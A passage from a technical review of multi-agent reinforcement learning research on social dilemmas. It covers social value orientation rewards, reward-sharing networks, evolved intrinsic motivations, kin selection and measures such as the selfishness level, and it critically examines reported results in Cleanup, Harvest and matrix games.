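reward angle = atan(others' mean reward / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn anything. Each agent has a target angle, its SVO, and loses reward for missing it:

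u_i = r_i − w × |target angle − reward angle|

The weight w sets how much a miss matters. As in the inequity aversion experiments, the agents smooth rewards over time before comparing them.

Suppose an agent earns 3 while the others earn 1 on average, its target reward angle is 45°, and the penalty weight w is 0.2. Its actual reward angle is atan(1/3), or 18.4°, which is 26.6° below the target. That gap is 0.46 radians, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.46, or about 0.09, and the training reward is 3 − 0.09 = 2.91.

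This penalty depends on the ratio between the agent's earnings and the others', not on how much the group earns. If the agent earned 30 and the others 10, the penalty would still be 0.09. It would also be 0.09 if the agent earned 1 and the others 3, and the agent could then remove it by bringing the others down to 1. A target of 45° therefore works like envy and guilt combined, and McKee and colleagues compare it to inequity aversion. An agent with a target of 90° avoids the penalty entirely if it earns nothing and the others earn any positive amount.

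The penalty is also bounded, because an agent can miss its target by at most 90° (1.57 radians) when targets and rewards are never negative. At w = 0.2, the largest penalty is 0.31 points per step, or 314 over an episode of 1,000 steps. In the HarvestPatch populations with the highest returns, the average agent earned about 311 points from apples. An agent with a target of 90° still counts its own apples in full, and they may be worth the penalty, so it is not selfless in the sense of k = 1.

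### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches. For each episode, they drew five agents at random from the population, so an agent could not rely on the same four partners to do the cleaning.

Each game had 12 uniform populations, four with each of the targets 0°, 45° and 90°, and 80 mixed populations. Targets in the mixed populations came from normal distributions with five means, from 15° to 75°, and four standard deviations, from 5.6° to 11.3°, with four populations for each combination. McKee and colleagues chose w in advance as the value that worked best for uniform altruists (0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup), so the choice did not favour the mixed populations.

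The table gives the mean collective return, with its standard deviation in brackets, and the mean equality:

| Population | Return, HarvestPatch | Return, Cleanup | Equality, HarvestPatch | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 (102) | −10 (12) | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (52) | 1 (2) | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 (248) | 564 (235) | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 (575) | 0 (6) | 0.90 | 0.34 |
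| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 (107) | 2 (2) | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (236) | 6 (7) | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 (122) | 319 (335) | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (233) | 1,939 (561) | 0.76 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, populations with a mean target angle below 60° earned almost nothing. Mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much as uniformly altruistic populations. In HarvestPatch, uniformly altruistic populations earned the most.

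The uniform altruists divided their earnings very unequally. Their equality score of 0.29 is what a group would get if 29 per cent of its agents shared all the reward and the rest got nothing. Most agents did the prosocial work and left the apples alone, while a few specialised in eating them. McKee and colleagues relate this to the lazy agent problem, because agents that rely on the intrinsic reward stop learning the game's own task.

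The formula favors such a split. In a group of five that shares equally, every agent has a reward angle of 45°, so agents with a target of 90° miss by a total of 225°. If one agent eats everything, the other four hit their target and the fifth misses by 90°. The group incurs much less penalty, although the agent that eats incurs more.

### Does diversity help?

McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations do better than uniform ones when judged on equality as well as total reward. But the mixed and uniform populations share only one average target, 45°. At that average, the mixed populations earned 98 points more in HarvestPatch, less than half their standard deviation, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The large gain in Cleanup comes from comparing a mixed population with an average target of 75° to a uniform one at 90°. There was no uniform population at 75°, so the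 effect of diversity can't be separated from the effect of the average target.

There is reason to think the average target matters. If all five agents in a group have a target of 75°, they miss by a total of 150° when they share equally and 135° when one agent eats everything. With a target of 90°, the totals are 225° and 90°. Lowering everybody's target by 15° therefore removes most of the advantage of the unequal split, even though the agents all still have the same target. This calculation considers only the penalties, but it means that a uniform population at 75° might also have done well in Cleanup.

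The second half of the paper reports median return, which stays low when a few agents earn everything. Mixed populations had higher medians than uniform ones, 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch (p < 0.001) and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup (p = 0.020). These medians are evidently on a different scale from the returns in the table. However, the tests pool all the mixed populations into one group and all the uniform ones into another, so they still compare different sets of targets. A third of the uniform populations were altruists at 90°, whose unequal returns keep the median low.

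A regression within the mixed populations is a better test of whether diversity itself helps, because it estimates the effects of the mean and the standard deviation separately. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median return when the mean was high (p = 0.030 for the interaction). In Cleanup, the interaction was not significant (p = 0.30), and the highest medians went with high means. The smallest standard deviation was 5.6°, so the regression does not compare diverse populations with uniform ones. There is therefore modest evidence that diversity itself helps in HarvestPatch and none in Cleanup, the game with the most impressive gain.

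Diversity clearly makes agents behave differently. McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population from each game, whose targets had a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, and recorded 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, so fewer agents harvested the same patch. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and left for the river while apples were still in view, instead of waiting for the orchard to run out. On the whole, agents were somewhat more selfish than their targets implied.

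This suggests that diversity could in principle help settle who cleans, because the agents with the highest targets in a mixed population have the strongest reason to do it. Agents in a uniform population don't differ in this way. Testing this would require comparing mixed and uniform populations with the same mean target, but McKee and colleagues recorded this behavior only in mixed ones.

### Practice partners for meeting strangers

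Diverse agents may also be useful as training partners, because an agent that always plays with similar partners can learn habits that fail with different ones. Du and colleagues say that an agent playing with strangers should cooperate with those that reciprocate and resist those that try to exploit it. They see exposing agents to sufficiently diverse behavior during training as a core challenge.

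McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) used SVO as one source of population diversity in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They measured diversity by how likely two randomly chosen agents are to act differently in the same situation. Larger populations and SVO targets both increased diversity, but training with more diverse partners improved agents' performance in only some of the four games.

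A follow-up tested the idea in several kinds of dilemma. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, kept the term SVO but changed the reward to

u_i = r_i × cos(target angle) + (others' mean reward) × sin(target angle)

This is a weighted sum, and no longer aims for a ratio. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* also treats SVO as a weighted sum, so results for "SVO agents" may refer to quite different rewards. Apart from its scale, the sum is the weighted average with

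k = sin(target angle) / (sin(target angle) + cos(target angle))

Targets of 60° and 75° correspond to k = 0.63 and k = 0.79. A target of −15° gives k = −0.37, so the agent gains when others lose.

Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents with SVO targets of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in grid versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In these games, two players collect cooperative or defecting tokens, and their payoffs depend on what each holds when they interact. They added a fifth agent, at 90°, for Externality Mushrooms, in which five agents eat mushrooms that benefit either the eater or the others. In every game, the agents behaved noticeably differently from one another, while agents trained without SVO all behaved much alike.

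They then froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent to do as well as possible against them. Finally, they tested the new agent with partners it had never met, including some that cooperate until their partner defects. For comparison, they trained other agents against frozen selfish partners, and in a variant of both methods they added earlier, less skilled versions of the partners. In the table, a score of 1 means the best result of any agent in every test and 0 the worst:

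| Game | Diverse partners | Selfish partners | Diverse, plus earlier versions | Selfish, plus earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 |

Training with diverse partners scored higher only in the first two columns of the Stag Hunt and Externality Mushrooms, by 0.020 and 0.007. These are small margins for three training runs. When training included earlier versions, selfish partners gave the better score in all four games.

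The difference in training partners is still a sensible explanation for the Stag Hunt result. Selfish partners always defected in this game, so an agent trained with them learned to defect too. An agent trained with diverse partners met both cooperators and defectors, and learned to cooperate mostly with the cooperators.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the limits of this approach. Its payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperation is dominant for any agent with k above 0.4. The agents at 60° and 75° therefore cooperated whatever their partner did, and the other two always defected. A selfish learner does best by defecting against all four. None of the four made its cooperation depend on the learner's, although several of the test partners did. Agents that care to different degrees vary in how much they cooperate, but a learner also needs partners that vary in how they respond to its actions.

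### Caring about particular agents

So far, each agent has cared about all the others equally, but an agent can also care about some and ignore the rest. *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath, 2022) describes this with a table of weights, where w_ij is how much agent i cares about agent j, and w_ij need not equal w_ji.

A weighted sum of rewards would be the obvious choice, but Haeri and colleagues got much better results by multiplying:

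u_i = r_1^(w_i1) × r_2^(w_i2) × … × r_N^(w_iN)

In one test, three agents moved towards three landmarks, and one agent was slower than the others. An agent earned between 0.67 and 1 per step when it was within 0.2 units of a landmark, and nothing otherwise. While the two fast agents are on landmarks and the slow one is still on its way, an agent that cares about all three gets up to 2 if its reward is the sum of their payoffs but 0 if it is the product, so the product gives it a stronger incentive to help the slow agent quickly.

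When each agent cared only about itself, the fast agents sometimes pushed the slow one away from a landmark, and the slow agent earned little. When everyone cared about everyone, a fast agent learned to push the slow one to a landmark before going to another itself. All three earned similar amounts, and the fast agents earned less than when they were selfish. When the two fast agents cared only about the slow one, they hovered around it and earned very little.

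In another network, agent 1 cared only about agent 2, agent 2 only about the slow agent 3, and agent 3 only about agent 1. Agent 3 did well because a fast agent cared about it. Agent 1 did badly because only agent 3 cared about it, and agent 3 was too slow to help. How much an agent gained from being cared about therefore depended on what the other agent was able to do. When each agent also cared about itself, all three earned comparable amounts. There were enough landmarks for everyone, so this was not a social dilemma.

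Haeri and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, but in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents in a network learn them. The weight w_ij is the share of agent i's reward that it gives to its neighbour j, and each agent's shares, including the one it keeps, add up to 1. Each agent therefore decides how much its neighbours gain from its success.

### Who cleans for whom

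Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, brought networks into Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent received its own reward plus the full rewards of the agents it cared about. They compared three rules for whom that should be:

- all the agent's neighbours in the network;
- only neighbours with whom it forms a triangle, in which all three agents are connected;
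- only neighbours on a shortest route to the most central agent, the one that lies on the most shortest routes between others.

In a star network, where four outer agents are connected only to a hub, the choice of rule greatly changes who cares about whom. Under the first rule, the hub cares about all four outer agents, and each of them cares only about the hub. Suppose an agent that cleans loses 2 apples and each of the other four gains 1. The hub counts all four gains, for a net gain of 2, so it has a reason to clean. An outer agent counts only the hub's gain, for a net loss of 1. Under the second rule, nobody cares about anyone, because a star has no triangles. Under the third, the outer agents care about the hub, but the hub cares about nobody.

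Gao and Ventresca report how far rewards go to agents that bridge separate parts of the network. In a five-agent star, their index equals 0.75 times the hub's share of the total, so it converts directly into that share:

| Whom agents care about | Hub's share, Harvest | Hub's share, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All neighbours | 3% | 0% |
| Neighbours in a triangle (here nobody) | 20% | 25% |
| Neighbours towards the most central agent (here the hub) | 38% | 66% |

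An equal share would be 20 per cent. In the same network, the hub therefore does worst when it cares about the others and best when they care about it. Under the first rule, the hub spent all five Cleanup runs cleaning and ate nothing. Under the third, the most central agents hardly cleaned in any network, while the others did the work. The Cleanup figure of 66 per cent is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 45 to 87 per cent.

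The same pattern appeared in larger and less regular networks. When agents cared only about others in their triangle, some specialised in cleaning and others in eating, and which agent did which varied between runs. Agents outside any triangle never cleaned but ate what the cleaning produced. Agents who cared only about a small group could therefore be exploited by everyone outside it, much as selfish agents can exploit guilty ones.

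In Harvest, the best-connected agents under the first rule usually fired the most and earned the least. In the wheel network, a ring of four agents around a hub, the hub fired less than any other agent early in training, then far more, and finally settled at a moderate level, still the highest of the five. Gao and Ventresca interpret the hub's firing as punishing agents that eat too many apples, on behalf of the agents the hub cares about. The hub's low earnings fit that reading, but their measure of aggressiveness counts shots without recording whom they hit. In the star network, the hub learned this behavior in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired at each other to get the apples, and the group earned less than in any other network.

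## Evolving the reward that makes agents care

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose how much each agent should care about the others. Hughes and colleagues, for example, tuned the envy and guilt weights by hand. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, instead found the intrinsic reward with a process modelled on natural selection. The evolved agents did as well in Cleanup and Harvest as the hand-tuned ones, but only when the researchers also controlled which agents played together or gave all the agents in a group the same intrinsic reward function.

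### Learning within a lifetime, evolution across lifetimes

Each agent has two neural networks. Its policy network chooses actions, and its reward network calculates its intrinsic reward. Training changes them at different speeds:

1. The training program draws five agents from a population of 50 to play an episode of 1,000 steps. It runs 500 such games in parallel.
2. At every step, the reward network turns information about all five agents' extrinsic rewards into an intrinsic reward.
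3. The policy network learns from the training reward (extrinsic plus intrinsic) by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the reward network stays fixed.
4. The program keeps a running average of extrinsic return (apples minus fines) over roughly the last 1,000 episodes. This is the measure of fitness.
5. Every so often, the program replaces networks of low fitness with copies of fitter ones. It makes small random changes to the copied reward networks, shifting some of their numbers by 0.1.

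This method is population-based training, which usually adjusts settings such as the learning rate during training. Wang and colleagues also evolved the learning rate this way. A copied policy keeps everything the original learned, so a new generation does not start from scratch.

Intrinsic reward does not count towards fitness, so a reward network spreads only if the behavior it encourages earns apples. Wang and colleagues argue that selecting reward networks by fitness also helps with delayed harm. Fitness covers whole episodes, so it includes the damage that selfish behavior does hundreds of steps later, and the evolved reward network can discourage such behavior as it happens.

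### What goes into the reward network and what comes out

The reward network takes in one number for each of the five agents, always starting with the agent's own. In the *retrospective* version, this number is a trace of that agent's extrinsic rewards, like the traces of Hughes and colleagues, and it fades by 2.5 per cent per step. In the *prospective* version, it is the agent's current estimate of the extrinsic reward it will receive in the future. If f stands for the list of five numbers, the network's output is

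intrinsic reward = v1 × max(0, w1·f + b1) + v2 × max(0, w2·f + b2)

where w1·f and w2·f are two weighted sums of the five inputs. Evolution sets the five weights in each sum, along with b1, b2, v1 and v2, which makes 14 numbers in all.

Even this small network can represent quite different preferences. If v1 and v2 are both zero, the agent is selfish. If w1 gives the agent's own trace a weight of −1 and each of the other four a weight of 1/4, the first term is positive only when the agent's trace is below the others' mean, so a negative v1 makes the agent envious. If w2 has the opposite signs, a negative v2 penalizes the agent for being ahead, which corresponds to guilt.

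Small weights are enough because the trace magnifies them, as it did for envy and guilt. Here one apple counts 40 times, so an agent with an overall weight of 0.025 on another agent's trace values an apple the other agent eats as much as one it eats itself.

### Why selection favours free-riders

In biology, altruism is behavior that lowers an individual's fitness and raises another's. As Martins and Nomura (2026) explain in *Beyond formal equivalence*, selection between individuals should at first sight eliminate it. The same problem arises when evolution selects reward networks by each agent's own return.

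Suppose an agent in Cleanup gives up 20 points by cleaning the river, and its cleaning brings 10 points to each of the five agents, including itself. Returns here are relative to a group in which nobody cleans. If all five agents care enough about the others to clean, each earns 5 × 10 − 20 = 30. If one free-rides, it earns 40 and the other four earn 20 each. The free-rider lowers the group's total from 150 to 120 but has the highest return, so evolution copies its reward network.

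This continues as free-riders spread. An agent that cleans loses 20 points and gets only 10 back, so it always earns 10 more by not cleaning, whatever the other four do. With random matching, carers and free-riders meet similar partners on average, so free-riders have higher fitness until no carers remain and every agent earns 0.

Wang and colleagues tried two solutions to this problem. One was *assortative matching*, in which agents play with others that have recently been about as cooperative as they are. If the population contains 25 carers and 25 free-riders, perfect sorting produces five groups of carers, who earn 30 each, and five groups of free-riders, who earn 0. Evolution still selects on individual return, but it now favours carers.

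Wang and colleagues sorted agents in Cleanup by how many steps they had spent cleaning in their last episode, and in Harvest by how far their return fell below the group's mean. The Harvest measure is crude because an agent that is merely bad at finding apples also ranks as cooperative.

In the other approach, all five agents share one reward network in each episode, drawn from a separate population of reward networks. A network's fitness is the group's collective return. In the example, a network that makes agents clean scores 150, and one that makes them selfish scores 0.

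This brings in selection between groups. Smith explains in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* that selection within a group favours individuals who don't cooperate, while selection between groups favours groups with more altruists. Agents that share a reward network have the same reward function, so selection within the group can't favour one reward function over another. Evolution still copies policy networks according to individual return, which favours agents that eat more than their share, but each copy keeps learning from the shared reward function.

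### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Wang and colleagues state final scores only for agents without a reward network, and show the rest as learning curves. The table gives their description of collective return with retrospective inputs:

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
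| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | Equally high | Equally high |

A group in Harvest scores 400 when all its agents collect apples as fast as they can. The agents with shared networks also matched the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, so evolution replaced the search by hand but did not improve on its result.

Neither assortative matching nor individual reward networks solved Cleanup on its own. Matching probably failed without a reward network because it affects only which agents play together and which ones evolution copies. Within an episode, each agent still learns only from the reward for apples it collects, so an agent surrounded by cleaners gets more reward by staying in the orchard.

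Selfish learners may do better if they can change partners during an episode. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses this mathematically. If agents always keep their partner or always switch, cooperating only lowers their own payoff in each round, and the population ends up defecting. Two conditional rules for staying or leaving raise cooperation, though not to 100 per cent, if agents differ enough in how cooperative they are at the start. In two-round episodes, the benefit of cooperating must also be more than four times the cost, but the required ratio is lower in longer episodes. Under these rules, an agent's behavior can affect which partners it has later in the same episode, so the return it learns from reflects those consequences. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, regrouped their agents only between episodes.

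The prospective version with a shared network did better than having no reward network, but it was less stable than the retrospective version and generally scored lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because agents must first learn to predict their rewards accurately, and until then the reward network works with poor information. The prospective version scored very highly when the researchers let learning signals pass between agents through these predictions, but the agents were then no longer learning independently.

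Groups with a retrospective shared network also divided the apples in Harvest very equally. They fined each other less often than groups with prospective or individual networks did, which explains part of their advantage. In Cleanup, equality was lower and less stable even when the group earned a lot.

### What the evolved networks rewarded

Wang and colleagues examined the most successful shared networks after 150 million training steps. In Cleanup, either v1 or v2 had evolved to nearly zero, so only one of the two terms affected the reward. In Harvest, both were large and had opposite signs. The weights on the individual agents were positive but otherwise arbitrary. With random matching, different agents filled the other four places in the list in each episode, so weighting one place differently from the others would have had little benefit.

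Wang and colleagues conclude that agents in Cleanup only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. This is closer to the weight k on others' rewards than to the guilt that Hughes and colleagues used in the same game. Harvest seemed to need a more complex reward that also kept others from eating too much.

Two terms with opposite signs can provide such a reward. Let x be a weighted sum of everyone's recent earnings, and suppose the network computes

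max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 10)

The result is 5 when x is 5, 10 when x is 10, and 5 when x is 15. An agent with this reward gets more when the group eats at a moderate pace than when it eats faster. Wang and colleagues report the signs and sizes of the numbers but do not plot the resulting rewards, so this is just one possible function that fits their description.

### Is group selection necessary?

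Du and colleagues say that the variant in which cooperation emerged was specifically a model of group selection. They add that this was expected, since maximising individual fitness does not by itself lead to altruism. Their summary leaves out one of the successful conditions, although Leibo co-authored both papers. Agents with their own reward networks, selected on their own returns, did very well under assortative matching. Selection on individual return failed to produce high returns only when matching was random.

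The claim is easier to defend if group selection is defined broadly. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that when similar individuals group together, each group becomes more uniform, which leaves more scope for selection between groups and less for selection within them. By that account, assortative matching also strengthens group selection. Many biologists go further and regard group selection and selection for helping relatives as two descriptions of the same process, but van Veelen (2020) argues in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* that they are not always equivalent.

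Wang and colleagues treat assortative matching and the shared network as separate approaches. Assortative matching needs a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent is, which an agent might learn to fake, while a shared network needs someone who can set every agent's reward function.

### Does the shared network assume what it should explain?

A critic could object that the shared network builds in the common interest that evolution was supposed to produce. In the earlier example, cooperation broke down because one agent's reward function could differ from the others', which a shared network makes impossible. The designer also selects networks by collective return, so evolution only finds the preferences that best serve a goal the designer has already chosen.

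Wang and colleagues reply that nature has comparable modules, which can spread separately from the individuals that carry them. Many bacteria take up plasmids, pieces of DNA from their environment or from other bacteria, and some cooperate as a result. In humans, a shared reward network might represent a cultural norm. Such a norm can spread because the groups that follow it do well, even if its spread does not depend on the success of particular members. Wang and colleagues concede that their model is not a typical case of group selection, because policies keep changing which reward network they use.

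A shared reward network also keeps agents' interests more separate than a team reward does. Each agent keeps its own extrinsic reward, and the network's input lists that agent's earnings first, so two agents in the same group can get different training rewards at the same step.

The comparison with norms explains how a preference could spread once whole groups share it, but not why an individual would keep to the norm when it could earn more by dropping it. The experiment with individual networks and random matching comes close to testing this, because each agent's preferences could evolve separately, and Cleanup groups earned nothing in it. The objection is therefore strong against the shared network as an explanation of how altruism evolved, but it matters less to a designer who trains all the agents and only needs a good reward function.

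### Caring in proportion to shared genes

Biologists have another explanation for altruism, which is that a gene can spread by making its carriers help relatives who carry the same gene. According to Hamilton's rule, this happens when relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, build relatedness directly into the training reward. Each agent has a list of artificial genes, and

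u_i = r_i + sum of h_ij × r_j over the other agents

where h_ij is the fraction of places at which the two agents' lists match. Agents with the genes 1111 and 1110 match in three places out of four, so h is 0.75. For a pair, this gives the same incentives as k = h/(1 + h), or about 0.43. That is just above the 0.4 needed to make cooperation dominant in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. Even for identical agents, k is only 0.5.

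The first experiment had 64 agents, one for every combination of six genes with two variants each. They played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. The agents could tell their opponents apart but could not see their genes, and learned a separate choice for each one. They cooperated with those for whom h was greater than c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. If b is twice c, an agent should cooperate with the 21 others that share at least four of its genes, defect against the 22 that share at most two, and be indifferent towards the 20 that share three. Without the added reward, all the agents defected.

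This agreement with Hamilton's rule follows from the formula. Cooperating changes an agent's training reward by h × b − c, whatever its opponent does, so a learner that finds its best action will cooperate when h × b is greater than c. In biology, the rule describes which genes spread, but these agents do not reproduce and their genes never change.

In the second experiment, agents could not recognise their opponents, so they had to treat them all alike. Rosseau and colleagues placed 64 agents in eight communities, each with its own combination of three genes, and varied the number of links between communities. If links within a community are ten times as likely as links between communities, an agent shares on average 75 per cent of its genes with its neighbours, and cooperating is worthwhile once b is about 1.3 times c. If all links are equally likely, the average falls to 49 per cent, and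 b must be about twice c. The agents did cooperate more when communities were more separate and when b was larger. Some also cooperated without the added reward.

Genetic similarity can produce groupings that fixed teams cannot. Rosseau and colleagues give the example of an agent A that shares 60 per cent of its genes with both B and C, while B and C share only 20 per cent. If food is so scarce that agents help only those that share more than half their genes, A is on good terms with both, but B and C are enemies. A might then mediate between them or side with one against the other. Rosseau and colleagues have not yet tested this in a game with many steps.

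Rosseau and colleagues name *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) as the closest earlier work. In that design, an agent's reward at each step is the sum of its genetic similarity to every living agent, including itself. Agents learned to survive and reproduce, but Rosseau and colleagues doubt that the results clearly show social behavior beyond that of teams. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does not use genes. It measures an agent's fitness by how quickly it completes its tasks, and defines relatedness by the agents' tasks and goals.

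Caring for relatives can also evolve without anyone building it into a reward. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) simulated up to 2,500 agents that ate plants, reproduced, and died when they ran out of energy. The agents had no reward and did not learn during their lives, but offspring inherited their parent's neural network with small random changes. An agent could feed a neighbour by giving up one plant's worth of energy, and could see which nearby agents were its offspring.

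Taylor-Davies and colleagues then made it harder for infants to survive alone, for example by making their attempts to eat fail more often. Where being fed extended infants' lives more, agents fed others more often and favoured their own offspring more strongly. This benefit explained about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding between runs (measured on a logarithmic scale). The link between this benefit and feeding was weaker when parents could not recognise their offspring, and weaker still when offspring were born at random places on the map instead of beside their parents. Being born nearby had much the same effect as assortative matching, because it put agents with similar networks next to each other.

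## How much of the reward must depend on others

In the experiments so far, researchers set the weight on other agents' rewards by hand or let evolution find it. Other researchers have tried to find the smallest weight that removes a given dilemma. In a game with a small payoff table, they can calculate it from the payoffs. In Cleanup and Harvest, they have to train agents at many weights and compare the results. The smallest weight also depends on what counts as removing the dilemma. One definition only requires the best outcome for the group to be an equilibrium, while a stricter one requires cooperation to be each agent's best choice whatever the others do.

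### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple of the group's total to each player's payoff:

u_i = r_i + a × (sum of r_j over all players)

The *selfishness level* of a game is the smallest a at which some outcome with the highest possible total payoff is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the total is 6 if both players cooperate and 5 if one defects. A player facing a cooperator therefore gets 3 + 6a for cooperating and 5 + 5a for defecting. Cooperating is at least as good once a reaches 2, so the selfishness level is 2. Apt and Schäfer's general method gives the same answer by dividing a player's gain from leaving the best outcome (5 − 3 = 2) by the group's loss (6 − 5 = 1).

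A level of 2 may look like more concern for others than it is, because the sum includes the player's own payoff. The player's own payoff has a weight of 1 + 2 = 3 and the other's a weight of 2, so the other's share of the weight is 2/5. This is k = 0.4, the threshold for greed found earlier. With n players, the conversion is

k = a × (n − 1) / (1 + n × a)

However large a becomes, k stays below (n − 1)/n, the value for a team reward.

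The selfishness level measures how tempting it is to defect, not how much harm defection does, and the payoff for mutual defection does not affect it. If that payoff rose from 1 to 2, the level would still be 2, although mutual cooperation would then earn the pair 1.5 times as much as mutual defection instead of 3 times.

Apt and Schäfer also calculate the level for larger groups. In their Prisoner's Dilemma for n players, a cooperator pays a cost and every other player receives a benefit. In their public goods game, players contribute money to a fund, which grows by some factor and then pays everyone an equal share. The table uses a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a factor of 3 for the public goods game:

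| Game | Players | Selfishness level a | Weight on others k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Public goods | 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Public goods | 10 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Apt and Schäfer conclude that the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes less acute as the group grows, but measured by k, it stays the same. In a group of any size, a cooperator loses 1 and raises the others' mean payoff by 2, so the weight needed on that mean doesn't change. The level a falls only because it multiplies a total over more players. In the public goods game, both measures rise as the group grows because each contribution brings any one person less.

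The selfishness level can also be infinite, as in Apt and Schäfer's Tragedy of the Commons. Each player takes a fraction of a shared resource, and each unit taken is worth less as total use rises. With two players, the total payoff is highest when each takes 0.25 and receives 0.125. If one player takes 0.26 instead, it gains 0.0024 and the group loses 0.0001, a ratio of 24. If it takes 0.251, the ratio is 249. The ratio grows without limit as the excess shrinks, so no finite a can stop a player from taking slightly more than its share.

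But taking slightly more does very little harm. With a = 2 (k = 0.4), the two players in equilibrium take about 0.545 of the resource between them instead of 0.5, and still get 99 per cent of the highest possible total payoff. Selfish players take two thirds and get 89 per cent. When cooperation is a matter of degree, the weight needed for a perfect outcome may therefore be far higher than that needed for a nearly perfect one.

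Selfish agents can do badly even in a game with a selfishness level of zero. The Stag Hunt has a level of zero because mutual hunting is already an equilibrium, yet selfish learners often end up foraging. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but found that the smallest a that achieves this is often infinite. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can gain by switching alone, whatever a is.

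### The largest share that agents can keep

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, set a stricter standard. They consider a dilemma resolved only if the best outcome for the group is dominant, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does. They also want a solution that self-interested agents would accept. A designer can give an agent a weight k, but a selfish agent has no reason to adopt one. Under *reward exchange*, agents instead sign a binding agreement before the game. Each keeps a share s of its own rewards and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i receives

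s × r_i + (1 − s) × (mean of r_j over the other agents)

This is the weighted average with k = 1 − s, but the agents are still selfish. Each agent benefits when the others do well because it receives part of what they earn.

The *self-interest level* is the largest share that agents can keep while the agreement resolves the dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is dominant only when k is above 0.4, as shown earlier. The self-interest level is therefore 0.6, and each agent has to give away just over 40 per cent of its rewards. The selfishness level gave the same k, but the two measures do not always agree:

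| Game | Both cooperate | Defect on a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Both defect | k from selfishness level | k from self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with more fear | 3 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 0.20 | Undefined |

In the Stag Hunt, agents have to give away a third of their rewards to make hunting the better choice even when the other agent forages.

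The last game is not a social dilemma under Willis and colleagues' definition. They require cooperation to raise the group's total whatever the others do, but here cooperating with a defector lowers it from 4 to 3. The game's fear threshold is k = 0.6, so cooperation would become dominant only if each agent had a larger stake in the other's rewards than in its own. In any game that meets the definition, agents never need more than equal shares of everyone's rewards, which amount to a team reward.

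Even when an agreement would help everyone, selfish agents may not sign it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that expects mutual defection gains from the agreement, because its payoff rises from 1 to 3. But in Chicken, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate anyway would get 4 by defecting and only 3 under the agreement. Willis and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method also needs a currency that all agents value equally and a way to enforce the agreement.

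### Giving more to those who matter most

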